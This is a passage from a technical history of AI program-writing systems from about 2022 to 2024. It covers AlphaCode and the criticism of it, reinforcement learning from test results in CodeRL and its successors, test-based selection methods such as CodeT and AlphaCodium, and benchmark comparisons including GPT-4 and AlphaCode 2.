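The team also reworded problems to test whether the model used the statement. One problem asked for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of samples solved it. When the statement asked for the smallest product instead, only 0.1% of samples solved the original problem. A wordier statement of the original task made little difference, with 19.4% of samples solving it. AlphaCode was therefore using the details of the statement, not just recognizing the type of problem and trying standard programs for it.

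Another experiment helps explain why contest problems were so much harder than HumanEval. Austin and colleagues had suspected that the hard part was finding the method, but had not tested this. Li and colleagues rewrote five problems to state directly what to compute. The share of correct samples at least tripled on every problem, rising from 12% to 56% on one and from 1% to 85% on another. The sample is small, and the team wrote two of the five problems, but the effect is large.

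*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) compared 44 AlphaCode programs for 22 problems with 31,736 human programs for the same problems. It split each program into overlapping runs of three tokens and defined the similarity of two programs as the number of runs they shared divided by the number found in either. On average, an AlphaCode program's similarity to the closest human program was 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs matched a human one exactly, all on problems with the lowest difficulty rating, 800. Only 3.3% of the runs in AlphaCode's C++ programs and 8.9% of those in its Python programs appeared in no human program.

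The data from Lertbanjongngam and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that AlphaCode mixes pieces of many people's code. The human programs were answers to problems newer than AlphaCode's training data, and three-token runs are so short that any two people's programs share many of them. The study does not report how similar human programs are to one another. Exact matches on very easy problems are also unsurprising, because there are few sensible ways to write a program of a few lines.

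Their speed measurements are more informative. They ran each AlphaCode program and the most similar human program on the largest permitted inputs. The human program was clearly faster for 11 of the 22 problems in C++ and 6 in Python, while AlphaCode's was faster for three in each language, by about two hundredths of a second at most. More than a third of AlphaCode's C++ programs took more than five seconds, often because of unnecessary nested loops, and one used over eight gigabytes of memory. These programs had counted as correct, so some of AlphaCode's successes on CodeContests would probably have failed in a real contest.

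### Davis's criticism and the later systems

The computer scientist Ernest Davis called AlphaCode astonishing but disputed the claim, made in some headlines though not by DeepMind, that it programmed as well as an average human. *A short comment on AlphaCode* (Davis, 2022) focuses on the number of discarded programs. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve a third of problems whose solutions were about 20 lines long. If the number needed grows exponentially with length, a 200-line program might take (10^6)^10 = 10^60 samples. Aaronson relayed a similar point from a colleague, who compared AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction, in which the useful signal shrinks with every added instruction.

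Codex's falling scores on chained instructions support the idea of exponential growth. The rate depends on the model, however, so Davis's arithmetic was reasonable for AlphaCode but did not describe a fixed limit. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's million, which would turn Davis's 10^60 into 10^20. By 2026 a single sample was often enough. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had a one-sample success rate of 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems. At that rate, the model would solve ten such problems in a row about once in six attempts.

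Davis also argued that AlphaCode relied heavily on the example tests and that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them. Li and colleagues found that removing the examples from the prompt lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score only from 13.8% to 10.4%. Filtering did depend on the examples, and without filtering, extra samples brought almost no gain. But a hundredfold drop is too high an estimate for easy problems. On one of them, 12% of the unfiltered samples were correct, so ten picked at random would include a correct one more than 70% of the time.

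Later systems learned to make their own checks. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 often writes a slow, simple program and compares its answers with those of its fast program. The paper also reports that OpenAI's earlier model o1 completed 63.9% of the tasks in HackerRank Astra, a set of software projects without public tests, on the first attempt.

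AlphaCode's designers wrote its selection procedure by hand, although the test inputs for clustering came from a trained model. The model learned to write programs from data alone, and J. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by GeekWire, said that AlphaCode has no built-in knowledge of how code is structured. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 reached a gold-medal score with 1,024 samples per problem and a very simple selection rule, which was to submit the 50 samples that had used the most computation. Hand-made selection is still useful, however. Ficek and colleagues draw up to 200 programs a round for five rounds, submit one from each of ten clusters, and give the judge's scores back to the model before the next round. A system they developed from this method scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

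In March 2022 Davis added that every problem he had looked at used the same input layout, with the number of test cases on the first line and the cases after it. A system that had seen only this layout might fail on any other. Li and colleagues had reordered the sections of the problem statement with little effect, but they had not changed the input layout, so their experiments do not answer the objection for AlphaCode. It is a weak objection to the later models, which also handle tasks without this layout, such as the multi-file projects in HackerRank Astra.

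## Mid-2022: CodeRL learns from test results

AlphaCode used the results of example tests only to discard programs, not to train its model. In July 2022 researchers at Salesforce, a business software company, proposed using test results both to train a model and to correct its programs. Their paper, *CodeRL*, applied the method to a model with 770 million parameters, about a sixteenth the size of the largest Codex, and reported the best APPS scores up to that time.

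### From imitation to reward

Until then, fine-tuning on APPS had meant imitation. For a problem D and a human solution with tokens w_1, w_2 and so on, training minimizes the loss

L_imitation = −Σ log p(w_t | D and the tokens before w_t)

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each next token of the human program. The Salesforce team saw two faults in this. The loss, like BLEU, rewards resemblance instead of correctness. Also, in training the model always predicts the next token after a correct beginning, while at test time it has to continue its own text. An early mistake puts it in a situation that it never met in training, and further mistakes follow.

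With reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole program, a computer runs it on the problem's tests, and the result sets the reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

These are the tests of the APPS training problems. The hidden tests of the test half play no part in training.

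A test result can't be differentiated, because a tiny change to the model's parameters does not change whether a given program works. It does change the probability P(W) that the model writes program W. The expected reward is Σ P(W) r(W), and since ∇P = P ∇ log P, its gradient is

Σ P(W) r(W) ∇ log P(W)

which is the average of r(W) ∇ log P(W) over programs that the model itself writes. CodeRL estimates this average from one sampled program at a time. Programs with a positive reward become more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

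Estimates from single samples vary a great deal, and a weak model's samples nearly all have negative rewards. CodeRL therefore subtracts the reward of a baseline, the program that the model writes when it takes the most probable token at every step. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the baseline does not depend on the sampled program. The sample now counts as good if it does better than the baseline:

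| Sampled program | Baseline does not compile | Baseline crashes | Baseline fails a test | Baseline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Crashes | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Fails a test | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passes | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

The zeros show a weakness of the scheme. If the sampled program and the baseline both run but fail at least one test, the model learns nothing from the sample, even if the sample passed 19 of 20 tests and the baseline passed none. This is probably common on hard problems.

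### The critic

A single extra space can stop a Python program from running, but one reward for the whole program penalizes every token equally. CodeRL divides the reward among tokens using a critic, a smaller second model that predicts which of the four outcomes will occur, given the problem and the program. The Salesforce team trained the critic on samples from the code model and on human solutions labelled as passing. One critic, built from the smallest GPT-2, was correct more than 75% of the time.

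The critic computes a list of numbers for each token, merges the lists by taking the largest value in each position, and makes its prediction from the merged list. Once it is trained, CodeRL applies the same final step to each token's own list. The result, q_t, is the probability that the critic would give to the actual outcome on the evidence at token t. The gradient of the reinforcement learning loss then becomes

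−(r(W) − r(B)) Σ q_t ∇ log p(w_t | D and the tokens before w_t)

where B is the baseline program. Tokens that reveal more about the outcome get more of the credit or blame.

Training has three stages. The code model first learns by imitation for up to ten passes through the training problems. It then writes sample programs, and the critic learns from them while the code model stays fixed. In the last stage, the code model trains on an equally weighted sum of the imitation and reinforcement learning losses.

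### One update by hand

Suppose the sampled program fails a test and the baseline does not compile. The difference is −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, so the sample counts as good. To keep the arithmetic short, let the program have only three tokens. The model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the critic's values for "fails a test" are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The reinforcement learning loss is

−0.7 × (0.2 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.9 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.72

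A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the score of a token with probability p increases log p at a rate of 1 − p. The upward push on each token's score is therefore 0.7 × q × (1 − p):

| Token | Probability p | Critic's value q | 0.7 × q | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
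| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.567 |

If the third token had only one alternative, and training changed the scores directly with a step size of 0.1, the token's probability would rise from 10% to about 11%. In a real model, the effect is less direct because the scores depend on shared parameters, and the imitation loss also trains the model towards the human solution.

This update makes a wrong program more likely because the program at least runs, which the baseline did not. It gives the most weight to the tokens that the critic scored as the strongest signs that the program would fail a test. Those tokens were also signs that it would run. If the baseline had passed every test, the difference would have been −1.3 and the same tokens would have become less likely.

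### Refining and repairing programs

CodeRL also uses tests when it attempts a new problem, but only the example tests are available then. The procedure, called critic sampling, starts by running a batch of programs, say 200, on those tests.

If some programs pass, CodeRL refines them. A second critic, which predicts only pass or fail, reads each one from the start and estimates at every token how likely the program is to pass. CodeRL cuts the program where this estimate is highest. If the part it keeps contains a token where the critic rated failure more likely than success, CodeRL cuts there instead. The code model then writes new endings for these beginnings. If 20 of the 200 programs passed the examples, each beginning gets ten new endings, and only the resulting 200 programs go to the hidden tests.

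If every program fails the example tests, CodeRL tries a repair before refining. The critic picks the most promising failed program and passes it to a separate repair model, along with the problem, the kind of failure and the type of error, such as an index out of range. The repair model, trained on pairs of faulty samples and human solutions, writes 200 attempted fixes. Any that pass the example tests go on to refining. The team allowed at most one round of repair and one of refining.

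One APPS problem asks for the greatest common divisor of a! and b!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. The smaller factorial always divides the larger, so the answer is the smaller factorial. For 4 and 3, the factorials are 24 and 6, so the answer is 6. A model trained only by imitation wrote a program that computed the greatest common divisor of a and b instead. The model with reinforcement learning wrote one that computed both factorials, which is correct but too slow when one of the numbers is very large. After critic sampling, the program computed only the smaller factorial and passed every hidden test.

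Other corrections were simpler. One only changed the order of two conditions. Critic sampling failed on another problem, where the program was too slow and needed a different method. Keeping the start of a program and regenerating the rest is unlikely to produce one. The example tests also limit the procedure, since many programs that pass them fail the hidden tests.

### The scores on APPS

The model was a new version of CodeT5, an earlier Salesforce model. With reinforcement learning and critic sampling, it scored higher than every other model in the comparison:

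| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on APPS | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 billion | No | 0.92% | 2.25% | 7.87% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Yes | 1.12% | 1.58% | 13.76% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Yes | 1.82% | 3.08% | 17.63% |
| CodeT5 with CodeRL | 770 million | Yes | 2.69% | 6.81% | 20.98% |

Salesforce presented the result as "outperforming many pretrained LMs of much larger sizes". The scores do show this, but the comparison with Codex is uneven. Codex had no fine-tuning on APPS, which had helped GPT-J a great deal, and a fine-tuned Codex would probably have closed much of the gap. (The pass@1000 column is also less reliable, because of the weak tests.)

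Critic sampling makes the comparison even harder, because the Codex figures for pass@1 and pass@5 come from plain samples, while CodeRL checked its programs against the example tests and revised them before submitting any. The gap was smaller when both systems could use the example tests. With 1,000 samples and one submission, CodeRL solved 8.48% of all problems and Codex 6.75%. Codex was ahead on introductory problems (22.78% against 17.17%), while CodeRL led on interview problems (6.78% against 2.64%) and competition problems (4.88% against 3.04%). This is roughly what one would expect if Codex was better at simple tasks and fine-tuning helped most with the style of the harder ones.

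CodeRL also solved more problems than a 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode model when each was allowed five submissions per problem. CodeRL solved 12.62% with 1,000 samples per problem, while AlphaCode solved 11.42% with 50,000. The 1,000 samples don't include programs that CodeRL wrote and then replaced.

### Where the gain came from

The Salesforce team also measured the effect of each change separately. For these tests it used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial programs at each step and returns the most probable complete ones. There was no critic sampling. The APPS test half has 5,000 problems, so each hundredth of a percentage point is half a problem:

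| Model | pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 0.68% | 34 |
| 220 million parameters | 0.94% | 47 |
| 770 million parameters | 1.30% | 65 |
| The same, with more code in pretraining | 1.56% | 78 |
| The same, with a better pretraining objective | 2.00% | 100 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 2.20% | 110 |

The extra code was 10.5 billion tokens of Python from GitHub, about ten times as much as in the earlier dataset. The original training objective was to fill in short gaps in existing code, which helps a model learn to read programs but not to write them. CodeRL therefore added a training stage in which the model was given the first part of a file and had to write the rest.

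Of the 76 problems gained from the first row to the last, 31 came with the larger model, 35 with better pretraining and 10 with reinforcement learning. The shares might have differed if the team had made the changes in another order, but pretraining and size clearly accounted for most of the gain. Reinforcement learning helped only on interview problems, raising the number solved from 31 to 45. The number of introductory problems solved fell from 66 to 62, and the number of competition problems stayed at 3. A net gain of ten problems is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

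The team also continued training in different ways after the first imitation stage, with these effects on pass@1:

| Further training | GPT-Neo | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12% | 2.00% |
| Imitation only | 1.10% | 1.50% |
| Imitation, treating the model's own samples as correct too | 1.12% | 1.76% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.18% | 1.64% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 1.44% | 2.20% |

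Reinforcement learning without the imitation loss made CodeT5 worse and barely helped GPT-Neo. More imitation also hurt CodeT5, because the model began to overfit, or memorize its training solutions. Combining reinforcement learning with imitation worked better than either alone for both models. Some of this advantage may come from more varied training data, since adding the model's own programs helped CodeT5 a little even when the training treated wrong programs as right. The combination scored only 0.20 points higher than imitation stopped early, but 0.70 points higher than imitation alone for equally long.

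Performance dropped most when CodeRL was trained with absolute rewards instead of differences from the baseline, because absolute rewards penalized nearly every imperfect program. Weighting all tokens equally also worked worse than weighting them by the critic's values.

Critic sampling had a larger effect than reinforcement learning. It raised pass@1000 from 17.78% to 20.98%, solving 160 more problems. Refining alone raised the score to 19.36%, and repair added the rest. The gain was smaller when one submission was chosen from 1,000 samples, from 7.71% to 8.48%. Repairing only the most promising program worked about as well as repairing two, and slightly better than repairing four.

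This gain required more computation. Without critic sampling, going from 200 to 1,000 samples raised the score from 12.12% to 17.78%. If that trend continued, about 2,500 plain samples would match critic sampling. Critic sampling generates two to three times the nominal number of programs, although refined programs take less computation because they reuse the beginnings of earlier ones. By this estimate, it was about as efficient as drawing more samples. Its main advantage was that it submitted fewer programs to the hidden tests.

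A later test casts more doubt on how much reinforcement learning contributed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, ran the released CodeRL model with ordinary sampling instead of critic sampling. It scored 1.30% at pass@1 and 3.32% at pass@5, compared with the published 2.69% and 6.81%. The CodeT5 model they trained by imitation alone scored 1.30% and 3.39%, so reinforcement learning had no visible benefit here. They also noted that *CodeRL* does not state how many programs critic sampling generates for each one it submits. Their reconstruction used five programs for pass@1 and 20 for pass@5, so the published pass@1 probably did not come from a single attempt.

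*CodeRL* reports that reinforcement learning improved both CodeT5 and GPT-J on competition-level problems under ordinary sampling, and that the gain grew as the number of samples increased to 200. Fewer programs failed to compile and more passed, but more also crashed, because programs that would previously have had syntax errors now ran far enough to crash. Many of the crashes happened while the program was reading its input.

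CodeT5 with CodeRL solved 63.0% of MBPP problems with 80 samples per problem and no training on MBPP, while Google's 137-billion-parameter model solved 61.4% after fine-tuning on the benchmark. But CodeT5 had already reached 60.2% after learning to imitate APPS solutions, so reinforcement learning added 2.8 points. Only 12.6% of the MBPP solutions shared more than half of their lines with the APPS training data, so copying is unlikely to explain the rest of the score.

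The small model beat the larger ones mainly because of suitable pretraining, fine-tuning on APPS and extra attempts at answer time. Even before reinforcement learning, it scored 2.00%, slightly above the fine-tuned GPT-J's 1.82%. Size still mattered, since pass@1 nearly doubled between the 60-million and 770-million-parameter versions of CodeT5.

### PPOCoder, RLTF and StepCoder

Three later methods kept CodeRL's basic idea and tried to get more information out of each program. PPOCoder and RLTF used the same 770-million-parameter CodeT5, so their APPS scores allow a fairly direct comparison:

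| Method | Successor: pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 | CodeRL: pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | 1.74% | 3.56% | 17.77% | 1.71% | 3.51% | 17.50% |
| RLTF, ordinary sampling | 1.45% | 3.78% | 19.92% | 1.30% | 3.32% | 17.78% |
| RLTF, critic sampling | 3.27% | 7.80% | 20.32% | 2.69% | 6.81% | 20.98% |

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PPOCoder, which uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that limits how far one update can move the model. PPO compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once a token that should be reinforced has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in the current round of training doesn't improve the training objective.

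PPOCoder also adds two terms to the reward. One measures how much of a human solution's grammatical structure appears in the program, and the other measures how many of that solution's links between variables appear. These terms give some credit to programs that fail their tests, but they bring back a preference for resembling a particular solution. PPOCoder replaces the imitation loss with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities.

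On APPS this made almost no difference. PPOCoder's lead at pass@1 was 0.03 points, or one or two problems out of 5,000. The CodeRL figures that Shojaee and colleagues used are also lower than the published ones, probably because those figures leave out critic sampling. PPOCoder did not reach the published scores. On MBPP the difference was larger, as PPOCoder solved 68.2% of tasks in 80 samples and CodeRL solved 63.0%. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this partly to dropping the imitation loss, which they think encourages a model to memorize APPS.

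Another of their experiments shows how closely such a model follows its reward. The model completed the last 25 tokens of a Python function, and the reward depended on whether the result compiled and how similar its structure was to the original. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share that exactly matched the original code barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. Compiling is a much easier goal than being correct, though the programs may still have improved, because an ending that differs from the original can also be correct.

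RLTF, from the Chinese company Tencent, changed where the samples came from. Liu and colleagues describe CodeRL as offline, meaning that it learned from programs collected in advance. RLTF keeps writing new ones with the latest version of the model, so the training deals with the mistakes that the model currently makes. It also uses more of the information in the test results. If an error message points to a line, the penalty applies only to that line. A program that runs but fails some tests receives a further reward of

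−0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed)

so passing 15 of 20 tests earns +0.675, where CodeRL's scheme gives −0.3.

RLTF beat CodeRL in every column with ordinary sampling. With critic sampling, it was ahead at one and five attempts but slightly behind at 1,000. That comparison is less certain because Liu and colleagues had to reconstruct critic sampling from its description. The gains were small in absolute terms. Imitation alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30%. The basic rewards raised it to 1.37%, the line-level penalties to 1.41% and the partial credit to 1.45%.

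*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of finding any correct program to reward. If a solution has three conditional statements and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it gets all three right only 2.7% of the time. StepCoder therefore starts by giving the model most of a human solution and having it write only the end. As the model's success rate rises, the starting point moves back until the model writes the whole program. StepCoder also excludes from the update any code that the tests never ran, since that code had no influence on the reward.

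Dou and colleagues removed or corrected faulty problems in APPS, which left 7,456, and named the result APPS+. They trained DeepSeek-Coder, a newer Chinese model with 6.7 billion parameters, and measured pass@1 on part of this set:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on APPS+ | 49.4% | 18.7% | 3.6% | 29.2% |
| Imitation | 50.1% | 19.0% | 6.4% | 29.8% |
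| Plain PPO | 53.7% | 20.1% | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| PPOCoder | 54.4% | 20.3% | 6.4% | 32.1% |
| RLTF | 55.1% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 32.7% |
| StepCoder | 59.7% | 23.5% | 8.6% | 36.1% |

StepCoder beat the other two successors, but the comparison did not include CodeRL. Its scores can't be compared with CodeRL's 2.69% because the base model, problems and tests all differ. DeepSeek-Coder already showed most of the apparent rise since 2022 before StepCoder's training. The curriculum contributed more to StepCoder's gain than the exclusion of unused code did. The score was 35.5% with the curriculum alone and 34.6% with the exclusion alone.

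The HumanEval results from the same experiments are a better argument for reinforcement learning than the APPS scores. Training DeepSeek-Coder to imitate APPS+ solutions lowered its HumanEval score from 78.0% to 55.5%. Reinforcement learning improved the model on contest problems without this loss. Plain PPO left its HumanEval score at 78.0%, and StepCoder raised it slightly to 78.7%.

StepCoder kept CodeRL's four reward values, as did *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024), which used them with PPO. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) still lists rare rewards and unstable training as problems for methods that judge only the final result. Successes should become more common as the starting model improves. At a pass rate of 1.3%, about one sample in 77 earns the full reward, and at 29% more than one in four does. Liu and colleagues' results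 with RLTF fit this, although they tested only two models. RLTF raised pass@1 by 0.15 points for CodeT5 and by 0.40 points for CodeGen, a stronger model with 2.7 billion parameters. The reasoning models of late 2024 were made by applying reinforcement learning to far more capable models than these two.

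## 2022 to 2024: larger general models raise the scores

In July 2022, the same month CodeRL reached 2.69% on APPS, researchers at Microsoft tested code-davinci-002, a newer Codex model, without fine-tuning it on APPS. It solved about 9% of the problems with one attempt at each. By October 2023, GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 22%. OpenAI kept the weights of both models private, so outside researchers who wanted higher scores had to work with prompts, extra samples and tests.

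### Choosing with tests that the model writes

AlphaCode and CodeRL used the example tests to decide which programs to submit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the model write tests of its own. The model gets the problem and an instruction to check a solution, and continues with lines that each give an input and an expected output. Many of these tests are wrong, so the program that passes the most of them may be wrong too. CodeT therefore groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group the score

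(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

Suppose the task is to square a number. The model writes three programs, which compute n × n, n² and n + n, and five tests: f(0) = 0, f(2) = 4, f(3) = 9, f(1) = 2 and f(5) = 10. The last two tests are wrong. The first two programs pass the first three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6. The third program passes every test except f(3) = 9 and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT submits one of the first two, although the third passes more tests. Like AlphaCode's clustering, the rule relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing with each other. It fails if the model misreads the problem in the same way most of the time.

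On HumanEval, code-davinci-002 solved 47.0% of problems with one sample and 65.8% when CodeT chose among 100 samples. A reimplementation of AlphaCode's clustering method reached 55.1%. CodeT raised the scores of all five models in the study, by 4.2 to 18.8 points, and code-davinci-002 gained the most. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed its larger gain to the better tests it wrote.

The gains on contest problems were much smaller. CodeT raised the model's score from 27.2% to 34.6% on introductory APPS problems, from 5.1% to 8.1% on interview problems, and from 1.8% to 2.2% on competition problems. On CodeContests it raised the score from 0.7% to 2.1%, although 13.9% of the problems had at least one correct program among the 1,000 samples. A useful test needs the correct expected output, which the model probably couldn't work out for most hard problems.

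Researchers still use the idea behind *CodeT*, though its scores are now dated. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement rule to throw out bad tests.

### Building programs from parts

Codex's pass rate fell by half or more with each instruction added to a task. *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid this by having the model write one function at a time. GPT-3 first proposes a method in plain English. Codex turns it into an outline that describes each function in one line and shows which functions call which. Codex then writes several versions of each function separately, and a search program runs combinations of them against the tests. Sixteen versions of each of three functions give 16³ = 4,096 possible programs, while Codex generates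 only about as much code as it would for 16 complete programs.

Parsel solved 25.5% of the competition-level APPS problems with eight outlines per problem and 16 versions of each function. The best earlier result from sampling Codex or AlphaCode directly was 14.5%. The comparison favors Parsel because Zelikman and colleagues count its budget as 8 × 16 = 128 programs, but recombining the functions gave it many more chances to pass than 128 ordinary samples would. The English plans alone do not explain the gain. Codex solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems when it wrote whole programs from the same plans with the same budget.

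The paper also has later results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Parsel raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 67% to 85.1%. But Parsel used CodeT's rule to choose the final program, and GPT-4 with CodeT alone reached 81.1% on the same tests with a similar number of samples. Splitting the problem into functions therefore added about four points. It helped mainly on longer tasks. The problems that GPT-4 solved only with Parsel took 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for the others.

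A team member with contest experience also wrote outlines by hand for ten random Codeforces problems from APPS and solved five of them in six hours. Parsel solved two when GPT-3 wrote the outlines, with eight attempts at each problem, so finding the method was still the hard part.

*CodeChain* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead reuses functions across attempts. The model writes 20 programs, each divided into functions, and CodeChain keeps the programs that pass the example tests. It groups their functions by similarity and adds the most typical function from each group to the prompt for the next 20 programs, with an instruction to reuse or adapt them. CodeChain runs up to five such rounds.

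CodeChain raised GPT-3.5's pass@1 from 22.3% to 30.2% on APPS and from 5.8% to 10.3% on CodeContests. However, the last round's programs followed up to 100 earlier ones, so this pass@1 does not measure success on a first attempt. Using CodeT to choose among programs GPT-3.5 wrote without CodeChain worked slightly better, with 32.5% on APPS and 11.3% on CodeContests. The two methods together reached 35.3% and 13.8%, so CodeChain's reuse of functions added two to three points to CodeT's scores.

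Asking GPT-3.5 to divide its code into functions lowered its score on a validation set from 26.0% to 22.4%. One round of revision then raised the score to 35.1% when the prompt contained selected functions, and to 30.2% when it contained whole programs. When Le and colleagues chose the whole programs without using the example tests, the score was 21.7%.

### A fixed sequence of analysis, tests and repair

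In January 2024 the company CodiumAI published AlphaCodium, which takes any model through the same steps on every problem. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, describe the sequence:

1. The model restates the problem in bullet points and explains why each example input leads to its output.
2. It describes two or three possible solutions in words and ranks them.
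3. It writes six to eight more tests, with attention to large inputs and special cases.
4. It writes programs until one passes a selection of the tests or it reaches a limit. In the second case it continues with the program whose output came closest.
5. It runs the program on the example tests and repairs any failures, using the error messages.
6. It does the same with its own tests, one at a time.

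If one of the model's tests is wrong, the last step will break a correct program by repairing it to pass that test. AlphaCodium therefore requires every repaired program to keep passing all the tests it passed before, starting with the example tests, which are known to be right. The design also assumes that writing a test is easier than solving the problem, because a small case can often be worked out by brute force. CodeT's weak results on contest problems suggest that this was only partly true of 2022 models.

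The gains on CodeContests were large. These are pass@5 scores:

| Model | Validation, one prompt | Validation, AlphaCodium | Test, one prompt | Test, AlphaCodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 33B | 7% | 20% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 44% | 12% | 29% |

With AlphaCodium, GPT-4 solved about 48 of the 165 test problems, up from about 20 with a plain prompt. But AlphaCodium needs about 100 model calls to produce five programs, compared with five calls for the plain prompt. Sampling 100 programs with the plain prompt and filtering them might have achieved some of the same gain, but Ridnik and colleagues did not test this.

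"Code Generation with AlphaCodium" also presents its method as needing 10,000 times fewer model calls than AlphaCode, which solved a similar share of the test problems by choosing ten programs from 100,000 samples. This estimate assumes that AlphaCode made a million calls to generate those samples. At one call per sample, the reduction is about a thousandfold, which is still large, though each GPT-4 call may have cost more.

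### GPT-4's two scores

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, slightly more than code-davinci-002 did when CodeT chose among 100 samples. But GPT-4's Codeforces rating was only 392, which OpenAI placed below the 5th percentile. AlphaCode's estimated rating had been 1238 a year earlier.

Part of the explanation is how OpenAI calculated the rating. It simulated each of ten recent contests 100 times, with ten attempts per problem, and converted each result into the rating at which a contestant who kept getting that result would settle. In about half of the simulations GPT-4 solved nothing, which counted as a rating of 0. The other half must then have averaged roughly 780, and its best contest gave about 1300. *CodeElo* (2025) lists human ratings from November 2024, which put 781 at the 29th percentile and 391 at the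 11th. Averaging in the zeros therefore made GPT-4 look worse than it was, but even 780 is well below the human median of about 1080.

The rest of the gap comes from the problems, since HumanEval seldom requires the solver to find a method. OpenAI's results on LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, show how quickly GPT-4's success fell as the problems got harder:

| LeetCode level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
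|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

Other tests from 2023 showed the same pattern. In *Unmasking the giant* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy on a set of algorithm questions fell from up to 75% on easy ones to as low as 0% on hard ones. *Humans are Still Better than ChatGPT* (2023) tested it on six problems from IEEEXtreme, a student contest. It scored zero on four, 70% on one and full marks on the other. Some of the problems GPT-4 solved may also have been in its training data.

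AlphaCode was a weaker model than GPT-4 in most respects, but it was fine-tuned on contest problems and generated up to a million samples per problem. GPT-4 had ten attempts per problem, with no filtering. The two ratings measure whole systems, so it is hard to tell from them how well a model like GPT-4 could do with AlphaCode's methods.

### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind carried out something close to that experiment in December 2023. AlphaCode 2 kept the overall procedure of sampling, filtering and clustering, but replaced AlphaCode's purpose-built model with Gemini Pro, a general model that Google had just released. Google DeepMind changed several other things as well:

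- It fine-tuned Gemini Pro on about 15,000 problems with 30 million human programs, and then on a smaller set of higher quality. The training objective was again GOLD.
- It produced several fine-tuned models with different settings and divided the samples among them, to get more varied programs.
- All the samples were in C++, because the Python ones had been worse.
- A second fine-tuned Gemini Pro estimated how likely each program was to be correct. The system submitted the program with the highest estimate from each of the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode had no such model.

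About 5% of the samples passed the example tests, which left around 50,000 candidates per problem. The pass rate for AlphaCode's largest model was 0.73% on its validation problems.

The test covered 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. With up to a million samples and ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, while AlphaCode solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contestants on average, and that AlphaCode did better than 46%. In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 beat more than 99.5% of contestants. The estimate includes a simulated time penalty, which assumes that the system takes the problems in order of difficulty and finishes after two hours. When people added further conditions for filtering out bad programs, the result rose above the 90th percentile.

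AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's performance with a million, but the saving in computation may be less than 10,000-fold. The technical report doesn't give how much computation a sample took in either system. It also has no experiments that separate the effects of the new base model, the extra data and the scoring model, so Google DeepMind's plausible claim that the choice of Gemini was "key" is untested. Performance still improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, and the full system was too expensive to offer to the public.

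### The scores from 2022 to 2026

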